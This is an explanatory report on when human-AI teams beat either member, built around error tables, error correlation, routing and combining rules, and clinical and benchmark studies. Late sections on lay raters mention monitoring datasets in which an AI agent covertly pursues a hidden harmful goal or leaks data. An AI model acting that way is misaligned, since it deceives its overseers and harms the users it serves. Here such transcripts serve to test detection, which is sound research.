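# Dividing work between people and AI when they make different mistakes

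## What it means for a person and a machine to make different mistakes

Much skilled work consists of judging one item after another. Radiologists decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, content moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and programmers decide whether a code change is safe to merge. AI systems now make all of these judgements too. When a person and an AI system make mistakes on different items, the two together can be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. A doctor who improves with an AI system's help but still does worse than the system by itself has not achieved complementarity. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the large majority of teams in experiments fall short in this way.

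### One hundred items

Suppose a person and a machine judge the same 100 items without seeing each other's answers. The person gets 80 right and the machine 85. How well they could do together depends on how much their errors overlap, which these totals don't show. A joint error table shows the overlap by counting the items that both get right, only the person gets right, only the machine gets right, and both get wrong.

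| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Human wrong** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the human or the machine would get 95 items right: the 70 that both get right, the 10 that only the human gets right and the 15 that only the machine gets right. This score is the perfect-selection ceiling. It is 10 points above the machine's own score because it includes the 10 items that only the human gets right. No real manager knows in advance who will be right, so a team may achieve very little of this possible gain.

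The ceiling moves when the overlap between the errors changes, even if both parties stay exactly as accurate as before.

| How the errors fall | Both right | Only human right | Only machine right | Neither right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 65 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Independent errors | 68 | 12 | 17 | 3 | 97 |
| Running example | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 95 |
| Every machine error is also a human error | 80 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 85 |

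If the errors are independent, the machine fails on 15% of items whether or not the human does. It therefore fails on 15% of the 20 items the human gets wrong, which makes 3 shared errors and a ceiling of 97. If every machine error is also a human error, the human can't correct any of the machine's mistakes. The ceiling drops to 85, the machine's own score, and the human adds nothing, despite still being right 80 times out of 100.

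Error correlation measures how much more often the two parties fail on the same items than they would by chance. In the running example, chance would produce 3 shared errors, but there are 5. The usual measure, the phi coefficient, divides that excess as a share of all items (0.02) by the product of the two standard deviations, √(0.20 × 0.80) × √(0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.143, which gives 0.14. The coefficient is 0 when errors are independent, and in this example it would be 0.84 if the human repeated every machine error. It can reach 1 only if both fail on exactly the same items, which is impossible when their error rates differ.

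The same calculation run backwards yields the ceiling. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on pairs of AI models that answer questions about images, derives it for two models, and the arithmetic is no different when one of the two is a person. With error rates *h* and *m* and error correlation φ:

ceiling = 1 − *hm* − φ √(*h*(1 − *h*)) √(*m*(1 − *m*))

The last term explains how a more accurate partner can be less useful. In one *SpecLook* comparison of 6,294 questions, changing what the second model saw of the image cut its error rate from 18.7% to 15.5%. But a larger share of its remaining errors were on questions the first model also got wrong. The error correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.54, and the share of questions both models got wrong rose by 0.41 percentage points, which lowered the ceiling by the same amount.

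The potential gain from combining people and current models can be sizeable. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that panels of three human raters were 62.5% accurate and Anthropic's model Sonnet was 65.3% accurate on the same 3,957 questions, with a ceiling of 78.0% for the two combined.

The ceiling applies only to a team that picks one of the two answers. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI system that reports no cancer. If the radiologist learns which regions of the scan led to the system's answer and considers them alongside the patient's history, the team might conclude that the tumour is benign, which neither had proposed. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) found simpler corrections in clinical data. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, they reanalysed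 a study in which 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and decided again. Of the 1,371 readings that both the endoscopist and the system first got wrong, 245 ended in a correct decision, though a second look at the clip may explain some of these. But the final decision was wrong in 173 of the 6,637 readings that both had first got right.

### What counts as a mistake

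A joint error table requires a reference label, the answer that counts as correct for each case. In many fields this label is an expert consensus, because nothing firmer exists. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested radiologists on chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists how probable each condition was, averaged their estimates, and treated the condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. "Accuracy" then means agreement with that panel. An AI system that detects something all five overlooked is marked wrong, and a radiologist who shares the panel's habits may score higher than they would if their answers were compared with the patients' actual conditions.

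Labels also come too late to help with the decision. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that researchers can establish complementarity only afterwards, on cases with known answers. If the answer were known when the decision is made, nobody would need the machine's prediction.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the errors are false positives and how many are false negatives. A false positive reports something that is absent, and a false negative misses something that is present. Suppose the 100 items are X-rays, 20 of which show pneumonia. The human misses 4 of the 20 and raises 16 false alarms, while the machine misses 5 and raises 10. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that a reader catches, is 80% for the human and 75% for the machine. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that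 a reader correctly clears, is 80% for the human and 87.5% for the machine. The machine is more accurate overall but misses more pneumonia, so a hospital that cares mostly about misses might prefer the human.

Many AI systems attach a probability to each answer, but these probabilities can be calibrated without showing which answers are wrong. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence are correct. The machine in the running example could state 85% confidence for every one of its 100 answers. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would be no help in finding the 15 wrong answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem in GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, whose confidence was distributed in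 much the same way over its right and wrong answers.

### Why the errors differ

The psychologist Paul Meehl was early to argue that a person can be right where a generally better formula is wrong. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules and found that the rules mostly did as well or better, but it also described an exception. In his example, a formula based on age, academic field and temperament gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible forecaster would drop the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they were too rare to matter in the data behind it.

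Campagner and colleagues still use the name "broken leg" for cases in which human judgement correctly identifies a machine's error. In the running example, these are the 10 items that only the human gets right. But people also think they have spotted an error when the machine is right. If the questions are yes-or-no, the human disagrees with the machine on 25 items, and the machine is right on 15 of them. A human who overruled the machine at every disagreement would score 80, the same as working alone. The team does better than the machine alone only if the person overrules it more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

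Meehl's doctor had more information than the formula, which is perhaps the easiest source of different mistakes to recognise. The AI system in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that used only the X-ray. A cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation; without a cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the patch could be blood. A radiologist can tell these situations apart by reading the patient's history, which CheXpert did not have. In content moderation, a moderator from the right town may recognise a local slang insult that a model with few examples of it classifies as harmless. Machines also have information that people lack. Hemmer and colleagues mention driver-assistance systems, which use laser measurements of the road that the driver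 never sees.

A person and an AI model with the same information can still reach different judgments because they learned the task differently. The model typically learns patterns from a very large set of examples and can detect variations too small for a person to notice. People need far fewer examples because they already have beliefs about how bodies, objects and other people behave. The model would therefore probably do better on faint but common patterns, and the person on unusual cases that require reasoning about causes. This is a tendency at most, and newer models also reason about causes.

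People also make mistakes because they are tired. A radiologist at the end of a long shift may overlook a nodule that would have been obvious in the morning, while an image classifier gives the same output for the same image at any hour. These lapses have little to do with which images the classifier tends to get wrong, so they push the error correlation towards zero. A blurred X-ray has the opposite effect, since the radiologist and the classifier both have to work from the same poor image. A machine is only one remedy for fatigue, since a rested colleague would catch many of the same lapses.

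Some disagreements arise only from different thresholds for acting, with no difference in knowledge. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist recommends follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. A radiologist who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm acts at odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. One who considers them equally bad waits for 50%. Both may agree that an X-ray shows a 30% chance of pneumonia, yet only the first will recommend follow-up. One of them will be wrong according to the reference label, so the joint error table will show an item that only one party got right, and the ceiling will rise. But nobody could have known whom to pick, because neither radiologist knew anything the other did not.

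### Routing, combining and advising

A person and a machine can share the work in three ways, which take quite different amounts of human time. The definition of complementarity doesn't include that time. Ferrario and colleagues argue for counting it, because a gain in accuracy may not be worth having if it takes prolonged deliberation or constant monitoring.

Routing sends each item to either the human or the machine to decide alone. One rule that Xu and colleagues tested keeps GPT-5-mini's answer if the model's confidence reaches a cut-off and otherwise takes the human's. In practice, people would have to judge only the items below the cut-off, so routing can require very little human work. In the running example, a perfect router would reach the ceiling of 95 by sending just 10 of the 100 items to the human. A real router has to send more because it cannot distinguish those 10 from the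 others. Each of the 15 items that only the machine gets right becomes an error if it goes to the human.

In combining, the person and the machine judge the same item separately, and a fixed rule merges their judgements. Campagner and colleagues describe two such rules for diagnosis: report the disease only if both flag it, or report it if either does. In the 20 pneumonia cases again, suppose the human and the machine share 2 misses and 3 false alarms, which make up the 5 shared errors in the table.

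| | Misses | False alarms | Right answers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4 | 16 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Machine alone | 5 | 10 | 85 | 75% | 87.5% |
| Both must flag | 7 | 3 | 90 | 65% | 96% |
| Either may flag | 2 | 23 | 75 | 90% | 71% |

Requiring both the radiologist and the machine to flag an X-ray is more accurate than relying on either alone, and nobody has to know who is right about which X-ray, but it misses more pneumonia. The gain in accuracy also depends on pneumonia being fairly rare here and most errors being false alarms, which a second opinion removes. Campagner and colleagues observe that accepting either flag may be the better rule when the disease is common. Combining judgements normally requires the radiologist to read all 100 X-rays. If both must flag, the radiologist need read only the 25 that the machine flagged, because the X-rays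 it cleared are already decided.

In advising, a person sees the machine's answer and then decides. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows radiologists who saw an AI system's results for scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Their diagnosis matched 97.2% of the system's negative results and 84.1% of its positive ones, so they overruled about one positive result in six. These figures alone don't show how often they were right to overrule the system. The median radiologist opened the image behind the alarm for only 32% of notifications.

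When the machine advises, a person still judges every item and also has to consider the machine's output. Any time saved must come from faster decisions, and the evidence for that is thin. In the embolism data, radiologists who opened the image finished their reports on positive cases 25.7 minutes sooner on average, but the median saving was 1.4 minutes, which suggests that a few very long delays account for most of the average. Agarwal and colleagues found that their radiologists took about as long with the AI predictions as without them.

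## When a mixed team can beat both of its members

Real teams settle some disagreements wrongly, so they are less accurate than they would be with perfect selection. They beat their better member only if they correct more of that member's mistakes than they overrule of its right answers.

### Gains and losses from overruling the machine

Suppose a team starts with the machine's answer to every item and sometimes substitutes the human's. A substitution changes the score only if exactly one of the two is right. The team gains an item if that is the human and loses one if it is the machine:

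team accuracy = machine accuracy + share of items where the team substitutes and only the human is right − share of items where the team substitutes and only the machine is right

In the running example, only the human is right on 10 items and only the machine is right on 15. If the team starts from the machine's answers and switches to the human's on 6 of those 10 items and 3 of those 15, it scores 85 + 6 − 3 = 88, which beats both the machine's 85 and the human's 80.

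The identity also explains the scores of the two flagging rules in the pneumonia example. Requiring both flags means overruling the machine on the 9 X-rays that it flags and the human clears. This removes 7 false alarms but loses 2 real cases, for a score of 85 + 7 − 2 = 90. Accepting either flag catches 3 cases the machine missed but adds 13 false alarms, for a score of 85 + 3 − 13 = 75.

A team that overruled the machine by coin toss would be less accurate than the machine alone, because the machine is the only one right more often than the human is. To beat the machine in the running example, the team has to switch to the human's answer more than 1.5 times as often when only the human is right as when only the machine is. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, derive a similar condition for people who see the machine's advice. Full automation is more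 accurate than advising if the machine's odds of being right, divided by the human's, are greater than the rate at which people ignore wrong advice divided by the rate at which they ignore right advice. Their formula assumes the human is equally accurate whether or not the machine is right. With odds of 85 to 15 for the machine and 80 to 20 for the human, it gives a break-even point of about 1.42. The true figure is 1.5 because the errors in the running example overlap more than they would by chance.

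To be that selective, the team needs some way to tell the 10 items from the 15. If it has only the two answers, and neither party leans towards yes or no, it can't do better than always following the machine, which is right in 15 of the 25 disagreements. In the pneumonia example, most errors are false alarms, so which party said yes is a clue to who is right.

### Why fixed weights fail

Many errors are a matter of degree. A doctor who grades the severity of a disease may be off by half a grade or by three. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, therefore work with losses, which measure how bad an error is. They divide the items into types and give the human a weight for each type. With a weight of 0.25, the team's loss is a quarter of the human's loss plus three quarters of the algorithm's. In one of their examples, half of the patient records belong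 to each type:

| | Human's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on human | Team's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| **Type 2** | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team beats the algorithm's loss of 0.50 because it gives more weight to whichever member is better at each type. If the weight were 0.5 for both types, the team's loss would be 0.625, halfway between the two members' losses. Any other fixed weight would also give a loss between theirs, so a team with fixed weights never beats its better member.

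Sensible weights may still not be enough. Donahue and colleagues keep the weights and the average losses from the table but make the members less different: the human's losses become 1.00 and 0.50, and the algorithm's 0.35 and 0.65. The team's loss is then about 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm's. If the algorithm is the better member on average, the exact condition for complementarity is:

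(average human loss − average algorithm loss) × average weight on the human < covariance of the weight with (algorithm's loss − human's loss)

The covariance is large when the human gets more weight on the types where the human does relatively well, and when the types differ a lot. In the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, equals the team's gain over the algorithm. In the less varied example, the covariance is only 0.10. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the team always uses one party's answer, the condition reduces to the substitution identity.

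A team can beat both of its members even when they struggle with the same type. In a third example from Donahue and colleagues, the human's losses are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47, so both do worse on type 1. The team still achieves a loss of 0.45 because the human is far better than the algorithm on type 2. Blurred images can therefore be harder for both without ruling out complementarity, as long as one does much better than the other on some kinds of image.

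But a type 2 patient in the table would have been better off with the doctor alone, with a loss of 0.35 compared with 0.46 for the team. Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity in their model always leaves at least one type no better off than under the human alone. That would be a serious objection if the types corresponded to, say, younger and older patients.

The result on fixed weights applies to a team that picks one member's answer at random with fixed probabilities, but not to one that averages its members' measurements. Donahue and colleagues average the losses rather than the estimates. They assume that the team's loss on each type lies between its members' losses, so errors never cancel out. When a team averages estimates, errors can cancel, and the average is often better than either estimate. If a radiologist measures a 20 mm tumour as 24 mm and the machine measures it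 as 16 mm, a plain average is exactly right.

The conditions are much easier to meet when errors can cancel. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove this for estimates with normally distributed errors in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. If someone knows how both the human's and the machine's estimates relate to the truth, they can use any machine estimate that isn't redundant to reduce the human's mean squared error. The guarantee is much weaker if nobody knows how good the machine is. Accuracy is harder to improve than squared error. For example, a second opinion that lowers the estimated probability of pneumonia from 90% to 80% may improve the estimate without changing the yes-or-no answer.

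### What confidence adds

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested how much people and machines gain from pooling their confidence as well as their answers. They used 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and distorted each at four levels to make 4,800 images. The 145 participants made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. The machines were five image classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to DenseNet161 (2017), all far behind current models.

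An image classifier gives every possible label a score. The Bayesian model assumes that people have such scores too, although they report only one label and a confidence rating. The correct label scores higher than the others on average, but noise can push a wrong label to the top. The noise in the human's scores may be correlated with the noise in the machine's, perhaps because both have trouble with the same distorted outline. The model uses images with known answers to estimate how strongly each party's scores favour the correct label and how closely the two sets of scores are correlated. It then calculates the most probable label for each new image. If the noise is independent, this amounts to adding the two parties' log-odds.

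A human's scores and a machine's correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. Averaged over the five classifiers, the mixed pairs were right on 93.3% of the least distorted images and 74.8% of the most distorted. Accuracy fell to 89.5% and 63.6% when the researchers combined only the two labels, without using confidence or correcting for the labels each member tended to confuse. The machine's confidence contributed more than the human's. Accuracy was 91.1% and 70.1% without the machine's confidence, and 92.8% and 73.8% without the human's. One likely reason is that the machine scored all 16 labels, while the human rated only the chosen one.

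Steyvers and colleagues also derived a bound on how far apart the members' accuracies can be. They compare the mixed pair with two humans and with two machines, which is a different test from comparing it with each member alone. Let *s* be the strength of a party's signal, meaning the correct label's average lead divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the two parties' scores. If both parties' scores are equally noisy, the strength *r* of the combined signal is given by:

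*r*² = (*s*_H² + *s*_M² − 2ρ *s*_H *s*_M) / (1 − ρ²)

A pair with a higher *r* is more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues plotted the bound with correlations close to those in their data: 0.33 for the mixed pair, 0.62 for two humans and 0.71 for two machines. With these correlations, if the questions are yes-or-no and the human is 80% accurate, the mixed pair is the best of the three when the machine's accuracy is between about 75% and 88%. Below that range two humans do better, and above it two machines do. If the human's and the machine's scores were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between about 66% and 98%. The image data showed a similarly narrow range, and pairs that included AlexNet, the weakest classifier, did not always beat two humans.

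If the mixed pair only has to beat each member alone, the same formula is much more forgiving. When the machine is the stronger member, the pair's advantage over it is:

*r*² − *s*_M² = (*s*_H − ρ *s*_M)² / (1 − ρ²)

A square is never negative, so the pair gains something unless the human's signal is exactly ρ times as strong as the machine's. When the human's signal is weaker than that, a higher correlation helps. The model then uses the human's scores mainly to estimate the noise that both parties share and subtract it from the machine's scores. This depends on knowing the correlation accurately.

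### A supposed limit on error correlation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim a much sharper limit. They use signal-detection theory, in which each member receives a noisy signal that tends to be higher when the correct answer is yes. The noise is normally distributed and equally large whichever answer is correct. A member answers yes if the signal exceeds a threshold, and is more confident the further the signal is from that threshold. According to their theorem, a rule that uses only the members' answers and confidence levels can beat both members if and only if their error correlation is below a critical value. For equally accurate members near 50% accuracy, that value is roughly their accuracy. For two members who are each 80% accurate, they put the limit at 0.8.

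The proof doesn't establish this. At its decisive step, Guo and colleagues assert without derivation that the more confident party is more likely to be right exactly when the correlation is below the critical value. For two members with equal accuracy *a*, the general formula gives a critical value of *a*²/(1 − *a*). At 80% accuracy this is 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. They note that the formula is exact only near chance, so the 80% example has no support. They also write that nearly perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors, but if the limit equalled the members' accuracy, it would be close to 1 for such members.

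The theorem has a counterexample within signal-detection theory itself. Suppose two members are each 80% accurate and their signals have a correlation of 0.98. Their error correlation is about 0.86, which is above the limit beyond which the theorem rules out any gain from combining them. Yet by the formula from Steyvers and colleagues, a team that follows whoever is more confident is right about 80.1% of the time, which is a tiny gain.

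More accurate members need less correlated errors to achieve the same gain. If both err at rate *e* and their error correlation is ρ, the perfect-selection ceiling is *e*(1 − *e*)(1 − ρ) above either member's accuracy. Two members who are each 80% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.5, can gain at most 8 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, they would need a correlation of about 0.11 for the same ceiling, and at 95% they could never gain more than 5 points, even if they never erred on the same case. The data in Guo and colleagues fit this gradual decline. Combining answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2% among the 2,153 human-machine pairs below the supposed limit, compared with 0.3% among the 1,847 pairs at or above it.

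### No rule is safe everywhere

Steyvers and colleagues could learn how people's and machines' errors were related because they had images with known answers. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask what a team can guarantee without such records. Each member gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and a fixed rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues prove that any such rule will be less accurate than both members in some situations, unless it in effect always follows the same member.

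An example with 24 items shows how this can happen. The rule here is to follow whichever party's probability is further from 50%.

| Items | Correct answer | Human's probability of yes | Machine's probability of yes | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 30% | No |
| 2 | No | 60% | 0% | No |
| 7 | No | 0% | 30% | No |
| 3 | Yes | 30% | 60% | No |
| 2 | No | 0% | 60% | No |
| 7 | No | 30% | 0% | No |

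Both parties are calibrated. The human gives a 60% chance of yes to five items, three of which are yes, and a 30% chance to ten items, three of which are yes. The same is true of the machine. Each alone would get 19 of the 24 items right. The rule answers no every time and gets 18. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 18, because the average is never above 45%, so the answer is always no.

The rule fails because calibration describes each party's probabilities separately. The machine's 30% is accurate over all ten items that receive it, but on the three of them where the human gives 60%, the correct answer is always yes. Anyone with records of both parties' past answers could notice this pattern, say yes whenever neither probability is zero, and get all 24 right. But in another hospital, the same pair of probabilities might nearly always mean no. The theorem doesn't contradict the gains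 that Steyvers and colleagues measured, because their model had learned the joint pattern from labelled images. Peng and colleagues point to independent errors as the other way a team can beat both of its members. This is why majority votes can work, but we can't simply assume that a person and a machine err independently.

Under the theorem, the only safe way to work together is for one party to make every decision unless the other is certain. When a calibrated party gives an answer a probability of 100%, that answer is always right, whatever the other party thinks. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the 5% of cases it gets wrong might be exactly those on which the two disagree. Peng and colleagues give the example of tennis line calls, which are sometimes left to a machine when it is certain. Meehl's broken leg example is nearly the same arrangement with the roles reversed, since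 the formula forecasts every evening and the doctor steps in only for the obvious exception. The guarantee is weaker in practice because people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

### Corrections in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues use the substitution identity to derive a test for teams in which a doctor sees a machine's advice. "Human correction" holds if the machine is wrong in most of the cases where the final decision follows the doctor over the machine. "Algorithmic correction" holds if the doctor is wrong in most of the cases where the final decision follows the machine over the doctor. If the final decision always keeps an answer the two share, complementarity holds exactly when both conditions do. If the machine is also more accurate than the doctor, human correction alone is enough.

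They applied the test to seven studies in which doctors gave a first answer, saw the machine's answer, and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show the share of right answers that doctors kept when the machine was wrong and the share of wrong answers that they kept when the machine was right.

| Study | Doctor's first answer | Machine | Final decision | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
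|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |

Only the last three achieved complementarity. Human correction failed in the other four, where doctors who stuck to their answer over the machine's were right 39% to 49% of the time, compared with 59% to 83% in the three successes.

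In the knee MRI study, the machine was right on 1,242 of 1,548 readings. When the radiologists disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 440 times, 202 times correctly and 238 times incorrectly. Another 12 times, they changed an answer that the machine agreed with, which corrected one reading and spoiled 11. Their final answers were right on 1,242 + 202 − 238 + 1 − 11 = 1,196 readings, or 77%. The simple identity omits the last two terms, which cover changes to answers the machine agreed with.

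The machine was more accurate than the doctors in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. In the four failures, doctors kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the machine was wrong, a larger share than in two of the three successes. These teams failed mainly because the doctors also kept most of their wrong answers when the machine was right, so they would have done better to follow it more often. The counts don't support the explanation given by Campagner and colleagues, who describe a "dominance trap" in which a strong machine can discourage doctors from correcting its mistakes.

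A strong machine makes complementarity harder because the person has fewer chances to correct it than to wrongly overrule it. In the bleeding study, only the machine was right on 1,025 readings and only the doctor on 485. To beat the machine, the doctors had to keep their right answers on these readings at more than twice the rate they kept their wrong ones, but they kept them at only 1.3 times the rate. The seven studies also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the machine's strength. All four that failed to show complementarity used simulated AI systems, while two of the three that showed it used real ones. Every doctor committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

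## How far human and machine errors overlap, and whether the overlap can be reduced

Researchers need people's unaided answers to measure error correlation, such as the doctors' first answers in those seven studies, because people who have seen the machine's answer tend to repeat its errors. In the running example, the correlation was 0.14.

### What can distort the figure

Studies that compare people with image classifiers often use a related measure called error consistency, from *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It is based on the number of items that both parties get right or both get wrong. The running example has 75 such items, and chance would produce 71. Error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, (75 − 71) / (100 − 71), which is also 0.14.

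A hundred items are too few to establish a correlation this small. Two parties with these accuracies would share five or more errors about 15% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) warn that measured values of error consistency are typically noisy and that researchers had been publishing them without confidence intervals. They show how to calculate these intervals by resampling.

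Wrong reference labels can make human and machine errors seem to overlap more than they do. Suppose the human and the machine make independent errors on 100 yes-or-no items, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. Most of the mislabelled items are ones that both parties got right, and each of these is wrongly counted as a shared error. The expected number of shared errors rises from 3 to 6.25 and the error correlation from 0 to 0.12, almost as high as in the running example. Shi and colleagues found an item like this in their data. Raters had followed an AI model in calling a transcript of an AI agent suspicious, which was counted as a mistake. The transcript did show the agent leaking data, but the label apparently recorded only whether the agent had completed its hidden task.

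The effect of bad labels may be small. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the average error per item by only 5.3%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana detect some shared errors without labels. They give two language models a pair of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

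Differences in item difficulty also produce overlap. Suppose half of the 100 items are easy and half are hard. The human gets none of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones wrong, while the machine gets 5% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones wrong. If their errors are independent within each half, they are both wrong on the same 10% of the hard items, which is 5 shared errors. The correlation over all 100 items is again 0.14, and the ceiling is still 95. But this correlation is no evidence that the two reason alike, because it would be zero on the hard items alone.

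Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of three-person panels and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026. They pooled eight datasets, some of which were much harder than others for both the people and the model. Judging by the accuracies on each dataset, these differences in difficulty account for only about a fifth of the correlation. The rest arises within the datasets, where some questions are also harder than others.

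### How much lay raters could add to GPT-5-mini

Xu and colleagues measured how often lay people could correct GPT-5-mini. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual knowledge, reasoning, long texts and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. They set aside one source because the model was 98.3% accurate on it. The model answered each question 20 times, and they used its most common answer. At least three online raters also answered each question, and the majority vote served as the human answer. On the 952 questions reserved for testing, the human answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's 68.9%.

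People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. If their errors had been independent, this share would have been about 15.5%, so the overlap removed roughly two fifths of the possible corrections. A perfect router, which would use the human answer in all of these cases, could still have gained about 9 percentage points over the model. The best real router gained 0.4 points, or about four questions, and reached 69.3% accuracy. The test was far too small to establish such a gain. Most of the possible improvement was lost because the router failed to identify most of the answers it should have replaced.

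The router relied on confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones on only some tasks. On 191 questions from eight datasets, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. On 306 transcripts of possible deception, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

Yet people could contribute a lot on some of the deception tasks. In one set of transcripts, an AI agent did office work and sometimes pursued a hidden harmful goal. The raters and the model disagreed on 60% of these transcripts, but would have disagreed on only about 51% if their errors had been unrelated. People noticed frauds familiar from everyday life, while the model detected irregularities such as wrong amounts in routine transactions.

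Some disagreements between people and AI mainly reflect different thresholds. Shi and colleagues had human panels and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. On one group of tasks, the panels correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that the panels accepted. But the panels also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 that the panels correctly accepted. The panels were more cautious, so they corrected many of the model's errors and added some of their own.

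Xu and colleagues also tested whether help from the model would make people better at correcting it. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed raters its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Across 122 test questions, the raters' individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The help worked mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, they adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

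With more data, Shi and colleagues found that showing raters three candidate answers from Sonnet can increase the overlap between human and machine errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, panels without this help were right 36.7% of the time, and panels with it were right only 20.6% of the time. The raters were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

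### When nobody knows how good the machine is

Measuring error correlation requires questions with known answers, which people often lack for a new task. Byun and Wilder give the example of a scientist who asks a language model to predict the results of many possible experiments. Comparing the model's predictions with the scientist's own takes little effort, but finding out who is right requires running the experiments.

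In their model, the truth θ is a normally distributed quantity. The human's estimate *H* and the machine's estimate *M* each follow the truth with some error:

*H* = λ_H θ + ε_H and *M* = λ_M θ + ε_M

The errors ε_H and ε_M are also normally distributed and may be correlated. The person knows how *H* relates to the truth and how *M* relates to *H*, but not how closely *M* follows the truth. Byun and Wilder look for a rule that uses *M* and has a lower mean squared error than *H* alone for every level of machine accuracy the person considers possible. This is easier than complementarity, because the rule doesn't have to beat the machine.

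Their rule uses the residual *r*, the part of *M* that *H* doesn't predict. If the machine usually says 10 when the human says 10, but says 14 today, the residual is 4. The new estimate is *H* + *b* × *r*, where *b* is a small positive weight. Byun and Wilder scale *H* so that it is the best possible estimate without the machine. The rule then improves on *H* if the residual tends to rise with the truth and *b* isn't too large. Their results imply that:

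covariance of *r* with the truth = *s* × (covariance of *M* with the truth) − (covariance of the two errors)

Here *s* is the share of the variance in the human's estimates that comes from error. The first term is positive for any machine whose estimates tend to rise with the truth. If the errors are negatively correlated, subtracting their covariance makes the total larger, so the residual points in the right direction. The person can then choose a *b* that guarantees a gain if they believe only that the covariance between the machine's estimates and the truth is above some positive minimum.

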